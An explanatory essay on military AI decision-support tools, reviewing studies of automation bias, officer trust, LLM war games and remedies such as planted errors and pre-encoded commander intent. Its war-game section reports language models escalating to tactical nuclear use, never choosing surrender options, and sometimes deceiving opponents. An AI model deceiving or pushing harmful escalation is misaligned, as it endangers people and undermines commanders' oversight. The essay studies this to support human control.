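A commander can set up Maven so that no strike goes ahead until an officer approves it. The objection is that when advice is fast, plentiful and usually right, the officer may accept it before thinking it through. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that planning tools have attracted little scrutiny because people wrongly assume these tools preserve human judgment.

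Relying on others is normal in command. A general doesn't recheck every analyst's work, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* accepts that handing technical details to software could, in a perfect world, leave people more time for larger choices. But a general can question an analyst and usually hears from several people. The officer looking at the truck on the coast road may have only a screen, and could lose the decision in three ways:

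- *Accepting without checking*: the officer sees the label "launcher" and approves the strike without opening the video.
- *Choosing only among the options shown*: the officer compares the battery and the aircraft carefully, but the patrol isn't on the list.
- *Lacking time or information to disagree*: the officer suspects that the load is timber but has 90 seconds and no other source to consult.

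Most experiments test for automation bias, the unchecked acceptance of a machine's advice. Many also measure the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice despite good reasons to follow it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats reliance as appropriate when people follow helpful advice and reject unhelpful advice. An officer who rejects all advice avoids automation bias but will also ignore a correct warning that the truck is harmless.

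### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Discussions of this question usually start with an experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024). Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Participants learned to compare each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide and practiced five times with feedback.

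Participants then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was wrong about half the time, regardless of how the adviser was described.

People changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted about half of the first answers. People therefore seem to have changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements, assuming that few changed an answer the adviser supported. This high rate of deference is less surprising given that the participants had identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone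 who is guessing has little reason to insist on an answer.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. The results compare different people, so they don't prove that a short course would make someone more gullible, but they are a reason to test whether it would.

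### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets took the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and civilians in 9 percent. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. This is encouraging for the Army, and the cadets' training is a plausible explanation. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but it cannot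 separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of person who goes there. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and they conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The figure probably overstates distrust by a wide margin, because the study appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 that the study counts.

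The objection is about advice that is usually right, which neither experiment tests. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a tool is right 99 percent of the time and an officer approves 300 of its recommendations without reading them. The record will look excellent, with 297 correct approvals, and the three mistakes will be hard to find.

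The experiments also made everyone answer before seeing the advice. An officer using Maven may see the label first and never form an independent opinion, so the error rates could be higher in a headquarters.

### Officers who trust AI too little

By contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found that serving Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from a close replica of a real AI targeting tool than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The paper reports two experiments with 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

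Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is one study with clear limits.

The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they check either one. If officers approved 80 percent of human recommendations and 70 percent of the machine's without examining any, the experiment would still show aversion to AI, even though nobody had really decided anything. To detect unexamined approval, researchers need to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many people catch them.

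Conditions in a war also differ from those in an experiment. Participants who know that researchers are watching may take more care than a tired officer weeks into a campaign. Journalists reported in 2024 that Israeli personnel had taken about 20 seconds to approve recommendations from Lavender, a system that suggests suspected militants as targets. The Israeli military rejected the reporting, and the review times are still disputed.

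Senior American officers also have doubts. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Each officer rated nine scenarios that randomly varied features such as precision, human control and casualties. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It was 0.47 in scenarios with the most civilian deaths.

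These ratings measure attitudes, and people don't always act on their attitudes. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment with 572 civilians, participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with a person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. People may have firm views about charity, however, and soldiers might still follow advice about something on which they have no view, such as a truck in a blurry image. Conversely, an officer who claims never to trust AI may routinely approve its recommendations.

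### Nobody chose the total

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that an officer can judge every target carefully and still not decide how destructive a campaign will be. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often left such targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with a system that generates 50 in a day.

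Each approval could be lawful and well considered while the combined destruction goes far beyond what any commander would have chosen at the start. This argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies with strong hostility toward an enemy would cause as much destruction without AI. One proposed remedy would presume a strike unlawful if it relied on such a system and the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow these strikes only against high-value targets. More simply, the commander could set a limit on strikes for each phase of a campaign and require a new decision to exceed it.

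### Language models in war games

If officers follow AI advice, its content matters. To find out what language models would recommend in a crisis, Rivera and colleagues ran a war game in 2024 in which models played eight invented nations over 14 days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. In its summary of the game, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback, so its behavior was a poor guide to that of the products a headquarters would buy.

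More capable models still escalate in war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

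Time limits seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's lesser attacks to that level.

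*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. The models recommended threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

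Although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, the results were far apart, at under 2 percent and 64 percent or more. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 percent of such games. The rest probably comes from the setting. Payne's models played leaders in a contest with a winner and a loser, against an opponent that kept escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time.

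The studies can't show whether models became more aggressive between 2024 and 2026, because the rules, roles and choices all changed. The models in Payne's study reasoned in more detail about their opponents' intentions and sometimes deceived them, so better reasoning did not by itself produce restraint. Newer models, which may behave differently, have since replaced most of those in both 2026 studies.

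### From a model's choice to a staff's decision

For a staff, the most useful finding from Jensen and colleagues may be how often the models contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff that asks once gets one answer with a plausible explanation and can't tell that a second request might produce the opposite advice. Asking several times would reveal this, but consistent advice isn't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

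The benchmark also shows how a fixed list of options affects a choice. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, which the original list of "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" had left out. A list that someone else wrote for a commander can likewise omit the option the commander would have preferred.

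None of these studies put a human staff between the model and the decision. They can show tendencies that a buyer should know about, such as how readily a model suggests nuclear threats, but not how often officers would notice and reject such a suggestion. A 2026 critique in War on the Rocks argues that games between models reveal little about nuclear conflicts that humans control. Another War on the Rocks piece argues for judging AI players against human play instead of perfection. Payne cites a 2024 US-China war game in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

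Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the effect of generative AI on human decisions as unexplored, although the US Army has used generative AI in planning exercises for several years. Researchers could test the effect directly by presenting several staffs with the same crisis, giving some a model that tends to recommend threats and others a more cautious one, and comparing the plans they send to the commander. If the plans hardly differed, the models' tendencies would matter much less.

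### Four remedies

Showing uncertainty is the easiest remedy to build into software, and some evidence suggests that it affects trained users. The West Point cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two. But both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on accuracy. In real use, a confidence score helps only if it matches the tool's record under similar conditions. A score of 94 percent should mean that about 94 of 100 such identifications are correct, and an enemy's new decoys could quickly make that untrue.

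With more detailed explanations, the Israeli participants no longer preferred human sources, and the abstract reports more thoughtful evaluations. But explanations have a similar weakness, because a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong answer. A test should therefore measure whether people reject more bad recommendations as well as whether they accept more good ones.

Requiring a reason for approval is meant to make the officer think. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, cites work on "cognitive forcing", which interrupts quick acceptance and can reduce over-reliance. But an officer can repeatedly type "confirmed by imagery" without looking at an image. A better method is to have the officer record a judgment from the raw evidence before seeing the AI's recommendation. This uses up some of the time the AI saved, so a headquarters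 might reserve it for the most dangerous strikes and a random sample of the others.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has published draft procedures for an officer with 90 seconds to approve a strike. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item. That would catch some mix-ups, but it doesn't check whether the score is right. A second procedure gives the legal adviser five questions, including whether the evidence shows a lawful target without relying on the AI. That last question is the right one for the truck, but in the site's example the lawyer has 30 seconds, or six seconds per question. Nobody appears to have tested these procedures.

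The case for training on known failures is probably the strongest of the four. Practice with a particular tool's mistakes teaches students where to look for errors, whereas a general lecture on AI could leave them at the overconfident point on Horowitz and Kahn's curve. This training requires a record of each tool's mistakes, and CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint officers to document AI flaws and user errors, much as the services already record accidents.

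Supervisors could also insert false recommendations into exercises and count how many the staff catches. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. If a team approves nine of ten planted errors, its approval is almost no safeguard. The planted errors should include omitted options, since a staff may learn to spot wrong labels and still never ask about the patrol. The exercise software must keep these errors out of real operations.

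Slowing some decisions deals most directly with the lack of time. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that meaningful control requires meaningful deliberation, for which faster decision cycles can leave too little time. A delay suits decisions that can wait, such as the one about the truck. Shortening the list of options, as in the calculation from the DASH experiments, also leaves more time for each one. But ten extra minutes help little if the officer has no new source to consult. The Cove's proposal for a second approver above a certain level of risk also helps little unless that person has different evidence or at least doesn't know what the first decided.

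### Building the intent in beforehand

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University accept much of the objection but reject the usual remedy. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, they argue that approval of the final strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that leave the commander little choice. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose putting the commander's intent into the software before the operation, as limits and priorities that govern each automated decision.

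They call this Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Their model divides a system's behavior by how quickly it changes. Slow-changing parts include the mission's purpose and policy limits, and fast-changing parts include reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(ƒ), sets how strongly each part influences the system. For a drone searching the coast road, the slow part might be to look for launchers without crossing a border, and the fast part might be to turn and follow a truck. If the slow part had the higher weight, the drone would be able to follow the truck for a while but not across the border.

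The article presents a concept without testing it, and its mathematics is imprecise. For example, S(ƒ) stands for the system's resulting behavior in the text but for supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, have since applied the idea to the Army's planning process, giving commanders, staffs and AI separate roles at each stage. The idea may suit planning better than a fast strike, because a planning staff has hours to notice that the software has misunderstood the intent.

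The approach first requires the commander's intent to be precise enough to encode. Suppose the commander wants to destroy launchers without needless harm to civilians. Software can't apply "needless" until someone defines it. If destroying a launcher adds 100 points and each expected civilian death subtracts 30, the program will accept a strike on a confirmed launcher with three expected civilian deaths but reject one with four. If a truck has only a one in six chance of being a launcher, striking it adds about 17 points on average, so the program will reject the strike if even one civilian death is expected.

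Many commanders would hate to write down such numbers, but they could test them on past cases beforehand, as an Aegis captain can with automatic rules. An officer approving strikes one by one may apply an equally harsh standard without noticing. However, a single exchange rate only crudely approximates the legal duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, because that judgment depends on the circumstances of each attack.

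The approach also requires someone to foresee the situations in which the software will act. The Patriot rule that matched a British Tornado failed because nobody had foreseen that case. Designers can program the software to stop and ask when it detects something unusual, but a timber truck that resembles a launcher won't trigger that check. A human subordinate, like the captain at the destroyed bridge, can work out what the commander would want in a case that nobody discussed.

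A language model might be able to do some of that interpretation from a written statement of intent, without a table of points. But in the benchmarks, models often gave different recommendations when researchers repeated the same question. A commander who used a model this way would first have to test it on many invented situations, and would have to keep a person available for decisions the tests didn't cover.

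Software can follow preset limits for routine actions and require an officer's approval for each strike. The commander would still have to understand the limits. If a contractor proposes the weights and a busy general signs them the night before an operation, the general has accepted advice without checking it, and that one approval will affect every decision the software makes the next day.
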